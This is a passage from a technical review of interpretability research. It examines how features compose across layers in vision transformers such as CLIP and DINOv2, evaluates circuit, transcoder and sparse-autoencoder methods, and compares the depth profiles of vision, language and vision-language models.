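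Most steps in the circuit at least partly carry a feature forward, so the circuit cannot be read simply as "green" and "round fruit" combining to make "apple". The group compared the directions of features in neighbouring layers and found that, for each feature in the circuit, the most similar feature in the next layer was in the circuit too. The strongest edges also connected the most similar features, except between layers 0 and 1, 3 and 4, and 8 and 9.

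The three exceptions are the best places to look for composition. Between layers 3 and 4, two features contribute about equally to L4#58 (feature 58 in layer 4). Their directions have cosine similarities of 0.44 and 0.48 with L4#58, and their sum has a similarity of 0.62. The group takes this as a sign that the two features jointly construct it. But when two nearly perpendicular directions are about equally similar to a target, their sum is closer to it than either one is. Another single feature in layer 3 is also more similar to L4#58 than the sum is, at 0.68.

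The group found that the error node plays a significant role between layers 8 and 9, where the Granny Smith feature first appears. The step that should show green and round fruit combining into an apple therefore depends partly on information that the layer 8 dictionary missed. The circuit shows what precedes the apple feature but does not fully explain how it forms.

### Curves, whiskers and freight cars

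The same method can explain a feature instead of a class if $m$ is that feature's activation. For L3#801, which detects the upper half of a curve, colour-contrast features in layer 0 lead to a line detector in layer 1, lines lead to a curve detector in layer 2, and curves and lines together lead to L3#801. Olah's group found the same sequence in InceptionV1. The circuits for curve detectors in DINOv2 and CLIP also combine lines at different angles.

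The curve circuit is better evidence for composition than the apple, because the type of feature changes at almost every step. The group's radial tuning curves, measured with artificial drawings, also support its curve detector labels.

Some object circuits show features for parts contributing to features for wholes, which the census could not reveal because its categories were too broad. In the supervised ViT's circuit for a tabby cat, whisker features recur from layer 2 to layer 5, and whisker and eye features in layer 8 contribute to a cat-face feature in layer 9. DINOv2's circuits for a hare and a goose share three features in successive layers, which progress from a simple shape to an animal's eye. One would expect such reuse if the network had a stock of parts. However, the feature descriptions come from top-activating examples, and each circuit explains only one photograph.

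In the circuit for a freight car, features for graffiti, containers and wheels in layer 9 feed a freight-car feature in layer 10. Graffiti is common on freight cars but does not define them. The researchers switched off the graffiti feature and one misleading feature in each of six other classes, then measured how well the network separates real examples from images containing only the misleading cue. The average score over the seven classes rose from 0.854 to 0.904, where 1 is perfect, and overall accuracy barely changed. The graffiti feature therefore influences the classification, but the experiment did not test whether it does so through the freight-car feature.

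### Faithfulness and causality

The group evaluated its circuits on 1,500 ImageNet images. Faithfulness measures how much of the class score survives when only the circuit's features keep their activations and all other features take their median values:

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(G)-m(\varnothing)}$$

$C$ is the circuit, $G$ is the full graph and $\varnothing$ is an empty circuit. To measure causality between features inside the circuit, the researchers switched off its features in one layer and calculated the average percentage by which its features in later layers weakened.

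| Model | Faithfulness, circuit | Faithfulness, random features | Causality, circuit | Causality, random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised ViT | 94.1% | 30.2% | 54.5% | 35.6% |
| DINOv2 | 85.1% | 27.5% | 54.8% | 33.9% |
| CLIP | 82.3% | 27.0% | 53.8% | 31.1% |

Each figure summarises circuits of many sizes, from no features to all of them. Random circuits score well above zero partly because the largest ones contain every feature. Circuits made of individual neurons reached a faithfulness of only 61.4, 42.8 and 32.4 per cent in the three models, so dictionary features are better units for building circuits.

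High faithfulness means that the chosen features are enough to produce the answer, but it does not show that earlier ones produce later ones. A circuit could score 100 per cent if its last layer contained the right apple feature and the earlier layers contributed to it in some unknown way. Causality comes closer to measuring whether later features are built from earlier ones, and on that measure the chosen features beat random ones by about 20 points, compared with more than 50 for faithfulness.

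Cross-Layer Attribution, a rival method from research on convolutional networks, selects features for their effect on the next layers and ignores the final output. In the group's own comparison, it tied with the new method on causality in DINOv2 and scored slightly higher in the other two models, reaching 57.2 per cent in the supervised ViT. Its faithfulness was far lower than the new method's, between 36.7 and 56.3 per cent. The features most closely linked to one another are evidently not always the ones that decide the class.

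The causality score also counts features that simply persist from one layer to the next. Switching off the feature for green in layer 3 weakens the feature for green in layer 4, whether or not any new feature is built from it. To isolate composition, one could recompute the score without pairs of features that have similar directions.

### Position, attention and combinations

Averaging over tokens removes the spatial information that made the evidence from InceptionV1 so convincing. In that model, the weights into the curve detectors are arranged in an arc, and the car detector responds to windows above wheels. The ViT circuits show that line features contribute to a curve feature, but not that the lines must lie along the curve. The circuits would also look the same if wheels above a container contributed as much as wheels below it.

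The edge formula can also miss how features combine. Suppose green and round both fire at 1, with medians of 0. One apple feature adds them and fires at 2. Another fires at max(0, green + round − 1), which is 1 when both are present and 0 when either is missing. A small increase in green raises both apple features by the same amount, so if they affect the class score equally, their edges from green get the same importance. But removing green would halve the first feature and reduce the second to 0. The Yonsei group acknowledges that its main analysis leaves out interactions between features. Removing features one at a time and then in pairs would reveal these interactions.

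The circuits also leave out attention. The gradients include its effects, but a circuit does not show which head moved what information between which patches. In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) address this with a graph whose nodes are whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks. They pair each image with a version in which plausible background replaces the object. They then go through the edges one at a time, replacing each edge's signal with the one from that version and deleting the edge if the class score hardly changes.

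In a supervised ViT-B, fewer than 10 per cent of the edges were enough for almost perfect accuracy on the target class. But when Żukowska and colleagues used different samples of images, they found different circuits for the same class. The number of shared edges divided by the number of edges in either circuit was 0.6 to 0.8, so two circuits of 100 edges each would share between 75 and 89. The researchers attribute the difference to redundancy, meaning that a ViT has several partly overlapping ways to recognise the same thing. The Granny Smith circuit may also be only one of several routes to the answer.

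These circuits include attention but have no labelled features, so they cannot show curve features being built from line features. No study of ViTs has yet combined token positions, attention heads and labelled features in one circuit.

### Transcoders and abstract concepts

A sparse autoencoder describes the vectors at one layer without modelling the computation that leads to the next. For this reason, *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) argues that such dictionaries do not cleanly expose the causal relations between features. An alternative is the transcoder, which predicts a feed-forward block's output from its input, as a sum of a few learned directions. Each feature reads from the residual stream along one direction and writes back along another, so the transcoder can stand in for part of the network's computation.

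In *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026) used transcoders to study how CLIP and DINOv2 get from a picture to an abstract concept. An icon for "angry", for instance, may show a fire and an upset face. If the networks build concepts step by step, colour and shape features should lead to a fire feature and then to "angry".

The researchers measure how much each feature contributes to the output with a score they call MassFlow. They start with one unit of credit at the output and work backwards, dividing each node's credit among the features that feed into it in proportion to their positive contributions. In CLIP, the share of credit for features representing objects, abstract ideas and written text rose gradually towards the output, which resembles the shift in the census. But features for colours, shapes and textures had the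 largest share at every depth.

Total MassFlow was highest in layers 0 and 1 and layers 4 and 5, and fell sharply after layer 6. Part of the early peak follows from how MassFlow is defined. In a three-layer model where every node divides its credit equally among all earlier layers, the output gives 1/3 to each layer. The last layer splits its 1/3 between the other two, which brings the middle layer to 1/2. The middle layer then passes its 1/2 to the first, which ends up with 1. Early layers collect more credit even though every split is equal. Ding and colleagues warn that credit is counted again at each depth, so the early peak is poor evidence that early layers contribute most. The peak at layers 4 and 5 is harder to explain this way.

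Individual paths varied in ways that a strict progression from simple to abstract features would not produce. Some stayed with colours and shapes until the output, some kept strong object features throughout, and some, on images of written words, went from simple strokes to text. The features' similarity in meaning to the target concept peaked early along some paths and dipped in the middle along others, rather than rising steadily.

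The researchers also tested the paths by adding noise to the features along them. Fairly strong noise on the features that carried half the MassFlow reduced the probability of the correct concept about sevenfold, while noise on a matched set of random features had hardly any effect. CLIP therefore uses the features on these paths, but the experiment does not show the order in which they build on each other.

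The labels make polysemantic features look more specific than they are, because a feature could only be labeled with things that a language model had found in the icon at hand. A feature for both red things and circles would be labeled "red" whenever the icon contained no circle. Caution is also needed because the activations are again averages over patches, and icons are much simpler than photographs.

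### Cross-layer transcoders on CLIP

With one transcoder per layer, a feature that persists through five layers can appear as five different nodes. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) explains how a cross-layer transcoder reduces this redundancy by letting a feature found in an early layer contribute directly to the output of later feed-forward blocks. Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, trained such models on CLIP's ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16. The prediction for the feed-forward output of layer $j$ is

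$$\hat{y}_j = \sum_{i\le j} z_i\,W^{i\to j}$$

where $z_i$ holds the feature activations found in layer $i$ and $W^{i\to j}$ translates them into a contribution $c_{i\to j}$ to layer $j$. In the Top-k versions, each token activates at most 128 features per layer. To measure how much of the prediction comes from layer $i$, the researchers project its contribution onto the whole:

$$S_{i\to j} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\langle c_{i\to j},\,\hat{y}_j\rangle}{\|\hat{y}_j\|^2}\right]$$

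with the average taken over tokens and images. Suppose three layers contribute (1, 2), (4, −2) and (−1, 0). The sum is (4, 0), and the scores are 0.25, 1 and −0.25. Scores always add up to 1, and a negative score means that a layer's contribution works against the total.

For patch tokens, each layer accounted for most of its own output, with small contributions from its neighbours. For the CLS token, many layers contributed, and several early ones contributed at least as much as the target layer. Layer 0 also contributed noticeably to patch tokens at every depth. Chatzoudis and colleagues suggest that edges and textures may persist in the deeper layers, which would be consistent with the colour features that Lim and colleagues found in layer 11.

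A layer's own features can score high even when the layer depends on earlier ones, because the transcoder's encoder reads the residual stream, which already contains everything the previous layers added. If layer 3 finds lines and layer 4 turns them into a curve, the transcoder may represent the curve entirely with layer 4 features. The score indicates where the transcoder read the information, but not every step the network took to produce it.

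Good predictions also did not require direct links between layers. When the researchers replaced all twelve feed-forward blocks of the ViT-B/32 on all tokens, accuracy on ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes, was 70.1 per cent with ordinary transcoders and 68.9 per cent with cross-layer ones. The cross-layer version has the advantage of offering a breakdown by layer, but it does not imitate the network better.

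### Four layers out of twelve

To test the scores, Chatzoudis and colleagues replaced only the last feed-forward block of the ViT-B/32 with the transcoder's prediction, a sum of twelve terms. For each image, they then either removed the highest-scoring term or kept only the top four.

| Images | Unmodified CLIP | All twelve terms | Highest term removed | Only the top four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-100 | 80.42% | 80.54% | 74.94% | 80.56% |
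| COCO | 43.12% | 43.26% | 42.98% | 43.02% |
| CIFAR-100 | 61.65% | 61.31% | 59.68% | 59.96% |

On ImageNet-100, four terms did as well as all twelve, while removing the most important term lowered accuracy by more than five points. On COCO, accuracy hardly changed in either case, but removing the most important term changed CLIP's output probabilities about ten times as much as keeping only four terms. On CIFAR-100, whose images are tiny, the four terms recovered little more than the eleven left after removing the most important one.

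This result shows that a few source layers supply most of the useful content of the last block's output. It doesn't mean that CLIP could classify images with only four layers, because the other eleven feed-forward blocks and all the attention blocks were still working normally, and the residual stream still carried their results. Comparing these four layers with four chosen at random would show how much the ranking contributes.

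### Where replacing early layers fails

The researchers also replaced longer runs of consecutive layers, always ending with the last layer, and each replaced block passed its errors on to the next. The supplement to *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* gives the accuracy for every starting layer. The figures below are for the ViT-B/32 on ImageNet-100, where unmodified CLIP scores 80.42 per cent.

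| First layer replaced | CLS token only | Patch tokens only |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.86% | 68.74% |
| 3 | 80.78% | 75.26% |
| 5 | 80.86% | 79.10% |
| 7 | 80.72% | 80.18% |
| 10 | 80.72% | 80.46% |

Replacing the CLS token's feed-forward outputs did no harm even from the first layer. Replacing those of the patch tokens was safe from about layer 7 onwards but harmful if it started before layer 5. The ViT-B/16 showed the same pattern with a smaller drop, from 84.34 to 81.40 per cent.

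On CIFAR-100, the same type of transcoder explained at least 96 per cent of the variance in layer 0 but only about 86 per cent around layers 7 to 9, so the reconstruction errors do not suggest that the early patch features are too complex for it. Small errors in the early patch tokens seem to do more damage than larger errors in later layers, as one would expect if later features depend on the early ones.

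The experiment cannot settle this, because every run that replaced an early layer also replaced all the later ones. The loss could come from errors accumulating over twelve imperfect blocks. Replacing only layers 0 to 4 would distinguish between the two explanations. The CLS token is also an easy case in the early layers because it has gathered little information there.

In the supplement, the researchers took a photograph of surfing and searched the training images for those with the most similar transcoder features in each layer. Searches using the CLS token returned pictures with similar colours and layouts in early layers, similar arrangements of people and objects in middle layers, and other pictures of surfing in the deepest layers. This agrees with the depth progression, but it again shows only the order of the features, and for a single image. Chatzoudis and colleagues leave it to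 future work to trace how the early features give rise to the later ones.

### Features that move during training

If a network builds later features from earlier ones, one might expect the early layers to settle first during training, like the lower floors of a building. Järve and colleagues found the reverse: deep layers settled first, and features mostly migrated towards the input. They followed features across the 12 layers of a small supervised ViT over 300 epochs. For each feature and epoch $t$, they computed the average layer at which they could detect it:

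$$m_t = \sum_{\ell} \ell\,P_{\ell,t}$$

where $P_{\ell,t}$ is the share of the feature's detectability in layer $\ell$. A feature detectable equally in layers 6 and 8 has an average of 7. They counted a feature as migrating if this average shifted by more than one layer between the start and end of its active life, and left out features spread widely over the network.

At most 4 per cent of the features from any starting point moved to deeper layers. Where movement towards earlier layers was strongest, features ended up about 2.5 layers closer to the input on average.

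The early settling of deep layers is compatible with bottom-up construction, because features need not be learned in the order they are computed. Layer 3 runs before layer 9 in every forward pass, but during training all the layers change together, and the error signal reaches layer 9 first. A dog feature in layer 9 can keep ranking the same images highest while the features that feed it are still changing. Because the method compares features by these rankings, the dog feature would appear stable.

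Migration towards the input is also consistent with later features being built from earlier ones. A network may at first use eight layers to compute a feature from simpler ones, and later use only five.

Features from early layers also lasted longest during training. Järve and colleagues relate this to the residual stream, which can carry an early feature through to the end of the network. But lasting through training is different from persisting across layers, since a feature could last for 200 epochs without ever leaving layer 1. They also found that features from the first layer became detectable across a wider range of layers as training went on, which is more relevant to persistence across layers.

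Features specific to one ImageNet class became more common during training. They made up 70 of the 825 active features the researchers examined from the first epoch (about 8%) and 461 of the 1,406 from epoch 300 (about 33%). Such features are also more common in deeper layers, but the researchers saw no notable relation between a feature's type and its migration.

The training recipe may have contributed to the finding that deep layers settle first. Järve and colleagues used layer-wise learning-rate decay with a coefficient of 0.75, which usually means multiplying the learning rate by 0.75 for each layer closer to the input. The first of 12 layers would then have about 4 per cent of the last layer's learning rate, so early layers would settle more slowly whatever they represented. The study covers only the CLS token, so it provides little evidence about the patch tokens in which lines and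 curves first appear. It is also limited to one small architecture, trained without repeats from other random seeds.

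## Where vision and language models differ with depth

Language models are also transformers, and their residual streams, attention blocks and feed-forward blocks work much like those of a ViT. They take in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and predict the next token at every position. Images cannot be the cause of a pattern across layers that appears in both kinds of model. Where the patterns differ, the most likely causes are the input, the training objective and how researchers trained the dictionaries.

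Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, provide the language side of the comparison. They sampled 100 dictionary features from every layer of two Gemma 2 models, which have 26 and 42 layers. For each feature, they used the logit lens to find the 20 tokens it favours most. The feature's input score is the share of the tokens that activate it most strongly which are also among those 20. The output score measures whether strengthening the feature makes the model more likely to produce one of them:

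$$S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{after}} - P_{\text{before}}, \qquad P = \left(1-\frac{r}{|V|}\right)p$$

The formula uses whichever of the 20 tokens the model ranks highest. Here $r$ is that token's rank among all $|V|$ tokens in the vocabulary, and $p$ is its probability. A feature that raises a token's probability from near zero to 0.8, putting it at the top of the ranking, scores about 0.8.

A layer 8 feature that fires on the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score close to zero. Strengthening it heavily made the model repeat "school", as if the preceding word were "primary". A layer 22 feature for "hair" had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and strengthening it moderately made the model write about a girl's hair.

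In the first half of both models, input scores were high and output scores were near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. In between, both scores were low.

| Part of the network | Typical features in language models | Typical features in ViTs |
|---|---|---|
| Early | particular words or word pieces in the text | colours, lines, positions |
| Middle | no close link to any single word | shapes, parts, and relations that are hard to name |
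| Late | particular words the model may write next | objects and, in CLIP, also activities, scenes and written text |

### Words and patches

The difference in the early layers comes almost directly from the input. Ignoring position, a language model has one possible input vector per vocabulary entry, about 50,000 for GPT-2. A dictionary with one direction per entry could reconstruct all of them perfectly with one active feature per token. A 16 by 16 pixel image patch has 768 colour values, each from 0 to 255, so the number of possible patches has 1,850 digits. A dictionary can't hold a direction for each patch, so it has to describe patches by properties they share, such as a colour or the angle of an edge.

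Language models might also start with single words because of something particular to prose, such as grammar. A transformer trained on medical records helps separate the two explanations, because it has a fixed vocabulary but reads no sentences. Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations*, studied FlatASCEND, a small model that predicts the next event in a patient's history. Each token is a coded event, such as a sedative or a test result in the highest band for troponin, a sign of heart damage. They trained TopK dictionaries of 3,072 features, with 16 active at a time, at ten points in the network.

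| Features in the outpatient dictionaries | Layer 0 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Fire on only one type of token | 45.7% | 0.5% |
| Average number of token types per feature | 2.9 | 29.9 |
| Fire within only one clinical category | 85.3% | 4.4% |

Nearly half of the features in layer 0 each detect a single token, although the model has never seen prose. This suggests that the discrete vocabulary matters more than language itself. For example, troponin concentration is a continuous quantity, like brightness, but a feature can detect a single troponin token because the researchers sorted the results into bands before the model saw them.

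The layer 0 result was almost mathematically guaranteed, since the 16 active features reconstructed the vectors there almost perfectly. FlatASCEND also predicts the next token, like a language model, so it cannot show whether single-token features would last as long under another training objective.

Sainsbury and colleagues describe the change from layer 0 to layer 6 as progressive abstraction. In layer 6, 92.2 per cent of features drew more than half of their activations from one clinical category, which suggests that a feature that fires on 30 kinds of token isn't just vague. One of these features, in a dictionary for intensive-care records, fired on three classes of drug that doctors combine to sedate patients on ventilators. However, the categories are broad, and only 21 per cent of features reappeared when the researchers retrained the dictionaries with different random seeds.

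Early layers of vision and language models are also similar in that most of their features describe the content of a single token, such as a word or a patch, and attention then adds context. This can happen very early in the model. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used cross-layer transcoders to study an 18-layer language model and found a feature in layer 1 that recognised the two-token name "Michael Jordan".

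### Hard-to-name features in the middle

The ViT census says that its hard-to-name middle features echo observations in language models. The evidence for vision is the Yonsei group's blind ratings, which were lowest in the middle layers. For language models, Ameisen and colleagues report that features tied to input words are common in early layers, features tied to the words the model will output are common in late layers, and those in between are "more abstract and require more work to label". They are describing their experience and give no ratings to support it.

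*SAEExplainer* (2026) introduces a model that writes explanations of features and scores them on how well they capture what triggers a feature and how the feature affects the output. Across five depths of the larger Gemma 2 model, all the scores dipped at the halfway point. The trigger scores then recovered and stayed above 80 per cent, while the effect scores kept falling and were lowest at 90 per cent of the model's depth.

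The low middle-layer scores in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* are weaker evidence because both scores compare features with single tokens. A feature that fired reliably on sarcasm would be easy to name but could still score close to zero on both.

There is evidence in both vision and language models that features are harder to explain around the middle layers, but people judged pictures in the vision work, and a model wrote explanations in the language work. The idea that the features themselves are similar is only an analogy. The Yonsei group's examples are vanishing points and the space between two objects, while those of Ameisen and colleagues include features for being inside an acronym. There is no common scale for comparing how abstract these features are.

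The dip could also occur without any difference in abstraction. The displays in the ViT census help raters least with middle-layer features, and explanations of language features may have the same weakness, since a middle-layer feature is far from both the model's input and output words.

FlatASCEND may also resemble the ViTs in how hard its layers are to reconstruct. In the ViT census, deeper layers generally needed more features or larger dictionaries, but the last two needed fewer. Sainsbury and colleagues report a similar U-shaped curve for FlatASCEND. On outpatient records, the variance explained fell from 1.000 in layer 0 to 0.848 in layer 6, then rose to 0.860 in the last layer. On intensive-care records, though, it fell from 1.000 to 0.895 and then to 0.884 in the same layers.

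### The next word and the image vector

A language model has to turn its final vector at every position into a probability for each token in the vocabulary, while CLIP only has to turn its CLS token into one image vector that is close to the right caption's vector. Late language features should therefore favour particular next words. CLIP's late features should represent what distinguishes one caption from another, since its training does not reward a return to the details of single patches.

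The high output scores in the last third of Gemma 2 fit this prediction. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) reports a similar trend in the 34-layer Gemma 3 4B for features that respond when the next word is likely to be one of a set of nouns. There were few of these features until layers 15 to 17, about 1,500 in layer 17 and about 3,500 from layer 24 onwards. The number of features for whole categories of nouns rose only slightly after layer 15 and then stayed constant until it jumped in the last layer, so most of the growth was in more specific features.

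*The Birth of Knowledge* (2025) applied dictionaries from the first layers of a language model to its later layers. The dictionaries' features activated strongly at first, faded through the middle of the network, and partly returned near the output. The paper suggests this may be because the first and last layers both hold details of specific tokens, while the middle layers hold more general information.

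*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) supports this with a model from the Llama family. Features shared by 9 to 15 languages were mostly in the early to middle layers, and features specific to one language were mostly in the middle to late layers. The paper relates this to an existing view that such models convert their input into a common representation, process it, and convert the result into the target language. Only 540 of the two million features in the dictionaries are language-specific, so little can be inferred from them about what most late features do.

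Unlike language models, CLIP appears to become less sensitive to the form in which a concept appears as it nears its output. Liu and colleagues found that its output groups photographs and drawings of the same kind of object. A language model's output must distinguish "dog" from "chien", even though both words express the same concept.

Late features in both CLIP and language models can promote particular words. Strengthening some of CLIP's features moves its output towards a single word, such as "dragon". A language model's vocabulary is part of the network, but CLIP only compares its image vector with texts it is given, so the researchers had to supply the words for that test.

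If the training objective explains the difference, a ViT trained to predict pixels should keep or regain simple features near its last layer. The masked autoencoder fits this, because some neurons in its last layer still respond to plain textures and its representation of orientation is still becoming more orderly there. AIMv2, which predicts image patches and text in sequence, does not fit, since its orientation-selective features decline earliest. Neither case is a clean test, because both models predict with a separate decoder that comes after the image encoder's last layer.

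CLIP's image vector comes from the CLS token alone, so dictionaries for that token match a language model's final vectors better than dictionaries for patches do.

### How many features are active at once

In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph and colleagues found that a patch token in CLIP's ViT-B/32 activates 300 to 700 features, compared with an average of 20 to 50 for a token in GPT-2. They describe the difference as 3 to 14 times, although these ranges allow ratios from 6 to 35. The number of active features per token (L0) stayed roughly constant across GPT-2's layers. CLIP's CLS token was about as sparse as GPT-2's tokens in the early layers but not in later ones.

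In *Prisma*, Joseph and colleagues give a range of 12 to 74 for GPT-2 and a figure of over 500 per patch for CLIP, with "comparable explained variance". They suggest four possible reasons for the gap:

- **Density.** Images may contain more information per token than text does, and may lack the property of language that a few words are very common and most are rare.
- **Patch size.** CLIP divides a whole picture into about 50 tokens, while GPT-2 can read 1,024 tokens of text at once.
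- **Token type.** The CLS token summarises the whole image, so it needs more features in deep layers than a patch does.
- **Training methods.** Researchers adapted the methods from language models, and methods designed for images might produce sparser dictionaries.

The argument about patch size is hard to assess because it is not obvious what length of text is equivalent to an image. At 500 features per token, an image has about 25,000 feature activations. A full 1,024-token text has between 12,000 and 76,000, so the gap disappears, but a 20-token caption has only 240 to 1,480. A better test would vary the patch size within CLIP. Lim and colleagues found lower L0 values in the ViT-B/16, whose patches have a quarter as many pixels, but they also trained their dictionaries differently.

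L0 is not a property of the network alone, because it depends on the sparsity penalty. Suppose a dictionary's directions have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. A feature whose direction matches the vector with a score of $s$ adds $(s-a)^2 + \lambda a$ to the loss if it fires at strength $a$, where $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. The best strength is

$$a = \max\!\big(0,\; s-\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\big)$$

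so every feature with a score below $\lambda/2$ is switched off. Take a vector with scores of 4, 2, 1 and 0.5. With $\lambda$ = 1, three features fire and the FVU is 0.05. With $\lambda$ = 3, only two fire and the FVU is 0.27. The vector is the same, but the second dictionary looks sparser because it leaves more out.

A larger dictionary can also reduce L0 without increasing the error, because it has room for a direction such as "apple" that can replace "green" and "round". The following figures all come from dictionaries trained with a sparsity penalty.

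| Model and tokens | Features in the dictionary | L0 |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, patches (the steering study) | 49,152 | 300–700 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, all tokens (*Prisma*, without layer 2) | 49,152 | 1,111–2,068 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, all tokens (Lim and colleagues) | 49,152 | 149–299 |
| LLaVA-Next, image and text tokens in its language model | about 32,000 | 5 |

The first two rows describe the same architecture and dictionary size, yet their L0 values differ severalfold. The last row comes from *Line of Sight* (Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2025), which trained dictionaries on five layers of a vision-language model. With an average L0 of only five, the reconstructions lowered the model's accuracy slightly when they replaced the image tokens, but reduced it almost to chance when they replaced all the tokens.

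A fair comparison would require training dictionaries of the same size on CLIP and GPT-2 with a range of penalties, then comparing their L0 at the same FVU, defined the same way for both. Neither paper by Joseph and colleagues does this. They say the explained variance was comparable, so the penalty is unlikely to account for the whole gap, but the size of the gap remains uncertain.

Matching the FVU may still not be enough, because what a dictionary leaves out of a vector can be harmful as well as useful. In *Prisma*, Joseph and colleagues found that CLIP's loss sometimes fell when they replaced its CLS token with a dictionary's reconstruction, and that this effect grew in later layers. They suggest the dictionary removes noise.

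In *ScopeSAE*, Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) report something similar for a Llama model. They trained one dictionary on vectors from several layers and chose the layer for each token by how much it contributed to predicting the next one. With 64 active features, the reconstructions lowered the loss by 0.20, whereas those from an ordinary TopK dictionary raised it by 0.10. However, they used the correct next token to choose the layer, which may have helped. Comparing the reconstructions' effect on each model's output, as well as their FVU, would show whether the part they miss matters.

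### Models that join vision and language

Many vision-language models pass the output of an image encoder to a language model as extra tokens, which lets researchers study image and text in the same layers. The image tokens have already passed through a whole ViT before they reach the language model's first layer, so an early layer of the language model is a later stage of processing for them than for words.

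Olson and colleagues trained one dictionary on the vectors that enter the language model of LLaVA 1.5 and another on its sixth layer. Features in both dictionaries fired on the same core regions of a picture, and those from the sixth layer fired on additional patches. They infer that visual features persist through the early language layers instead of turning into words at once. They call this preliminary, and it rests on a few images. Quite different features in two separate dictionaries can also fire on the same region, so the result shows that the location persists but does not establish that the meaning does.

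In a second test, they found that similar middle-layer features fired when LLaVA defined an object, such as a clock, and when it described a picture of one. But they took the features for the picture from LLaVA's written description, so both sets came from text. The overlap may show only that two texts about the same object share features.

Rajaram and colleagues asked people to interpret a sample of LLaVA-Next's features, once from the texts that activate them and once from the image patches. They counted a feature as multimodal if the two interpretations matched. The share of multimodal features rose from layer 8 to layer 24. But when they set all image tokens to zero after layer 12, the model's descriptions remained as coherent as before, which suggests that the model had already copied the image information it needed into the text tokens. Coherence is a weak test, because a coherent description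 can still be wrong. Even so, some of the multimodal features in late layers may activate on image tokens that the model hardly uses.

In *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) used a cleaner design, connecting a CLIP ViT-L/14 to the smaller Gemma 2 model and training only the linear map between them. Because the language model did not change, they could apply dictionaries that other researchers had trained on text. For each layer, they measured how well these dictionaries reconstructed the image tokens, how many features fired, and whether the descriptions of the strongest features matched the picture, as judged by GPT-4o.

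All three measures converged around layer 18 of 26. Before that, the image tokens did not resemble anything the dictionaries had learned from text. These earlier tokens may still have had meaningful features, because a dictionary trained on text cannot represent a purely visual one. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that CLIP's output fits the middle and later layers of a language model better than the early ones. This agrees with the comparison by stages, in which a ViT ends with objects and scenes while a language model starts with single words. However, the language model has already processed the image tokens for 18 layers by that point, so the match is not with CLIP's output alone.

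*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* found a similar delay in Gemma 3 4B, using a transcoder for each of the 34 layers of its language model. Features that combine how something looks with what it means did not appear until about layer 20. Earlier features mostly responded to either images or text. The transcoders also reconstructed the layers better when trained on images as well as text, particularly around layer 15, which the researchers take as a sign that visual information is integrated there.

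They traced how the model completes "This is the planet" for a picture of Mars. A general feature for planets led to more specific ones and finally to a feature for both the look of Mars and its name. When they suppressed the visual Mars features in the middle layers and activated Earth features instead, the later features and the answer changed to Earth. The Mars picture also activated features for space shuttles, although it showed none. Human experts chose and grouped the features in these circuits, so the examples show what the model can do but not how common such paths are.

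In both Gemma models, image and text start to share features at about the depth where features for the next word become common. In the smaller Gemma 2, the last third of the layers begins at about layer 17, and image tokens match text features at about layer 18. In Gemma 3 4B, next-word features multiply between layers 17 and 24, and joint features appear at about layer 20. A shared representation may be necessary only when the model starts to predict the next word. However, this comparison combines separate studies, and no experiment has tested the connection.

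The joint models do not clearly show the same progression from textures to objects. The main text of *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* describes fine visual patterns in early layers and objects and concepts in later ones, as in vision models. But its supplement says that the researchers could not reliably extract colours and patterns from the lowest layers, because the images that most activated a feature there rarely had anything consistent in common. It also describes number features in low layers that activate on pictures of numerals, so the models may represent the meaning of simple symbols well before layer 20.

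*Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) traced captions back to the image and found that nouns and adjectives depended on a few image regions. Its examples show which regions a word depends on, but they don't show whether simple visual features come before complex ones.

### CLIP's text encoder

CLIP's text encoder would allow the most direct comparison. It is a transformer that processes discrete tokens, but it shares the image encoder's training objective and outputs a single vector in the same space. Next-token prediction therefore could not explain any difference between the two encoders' features. No published study appears to have trained dictionaries on successive layers of the text encoder.

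*Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* evaluated dictionaries on CLIP's vectors for captions. With a dictionary 16 times as wide as the vectors, the FVU ranged from 0.02 to 0.73 depending on the type of dictionary and its settings, which is another reason to match reconstruction quality before comparing L0. These results do not show how features change from layer to layer.

Olson and colleagues trained a dictionary on the second-last layer of the text encoder in Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Version 1.4, which they used for their main examples, takes this encoder from CLIP. They examined only the tenth of the dictionary's features that fired on nouns, adjectives and adverbs. Strengthening single features added recognisable qualities to the generated pictures, such as old age, sunglasses or an anime style. At least some late features in CLIP's text encoder therefore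 represent visual qualities, as one would expect from a network trained to match text to images.

A dictionary for every layer would show where those features first appear. If the early layers had single-token detectors and the last layers did not return to particular words, that would be strong evidence that a fixed vocabulary explains the early part of a language model's depth profile and next-token prediction explains the late part.
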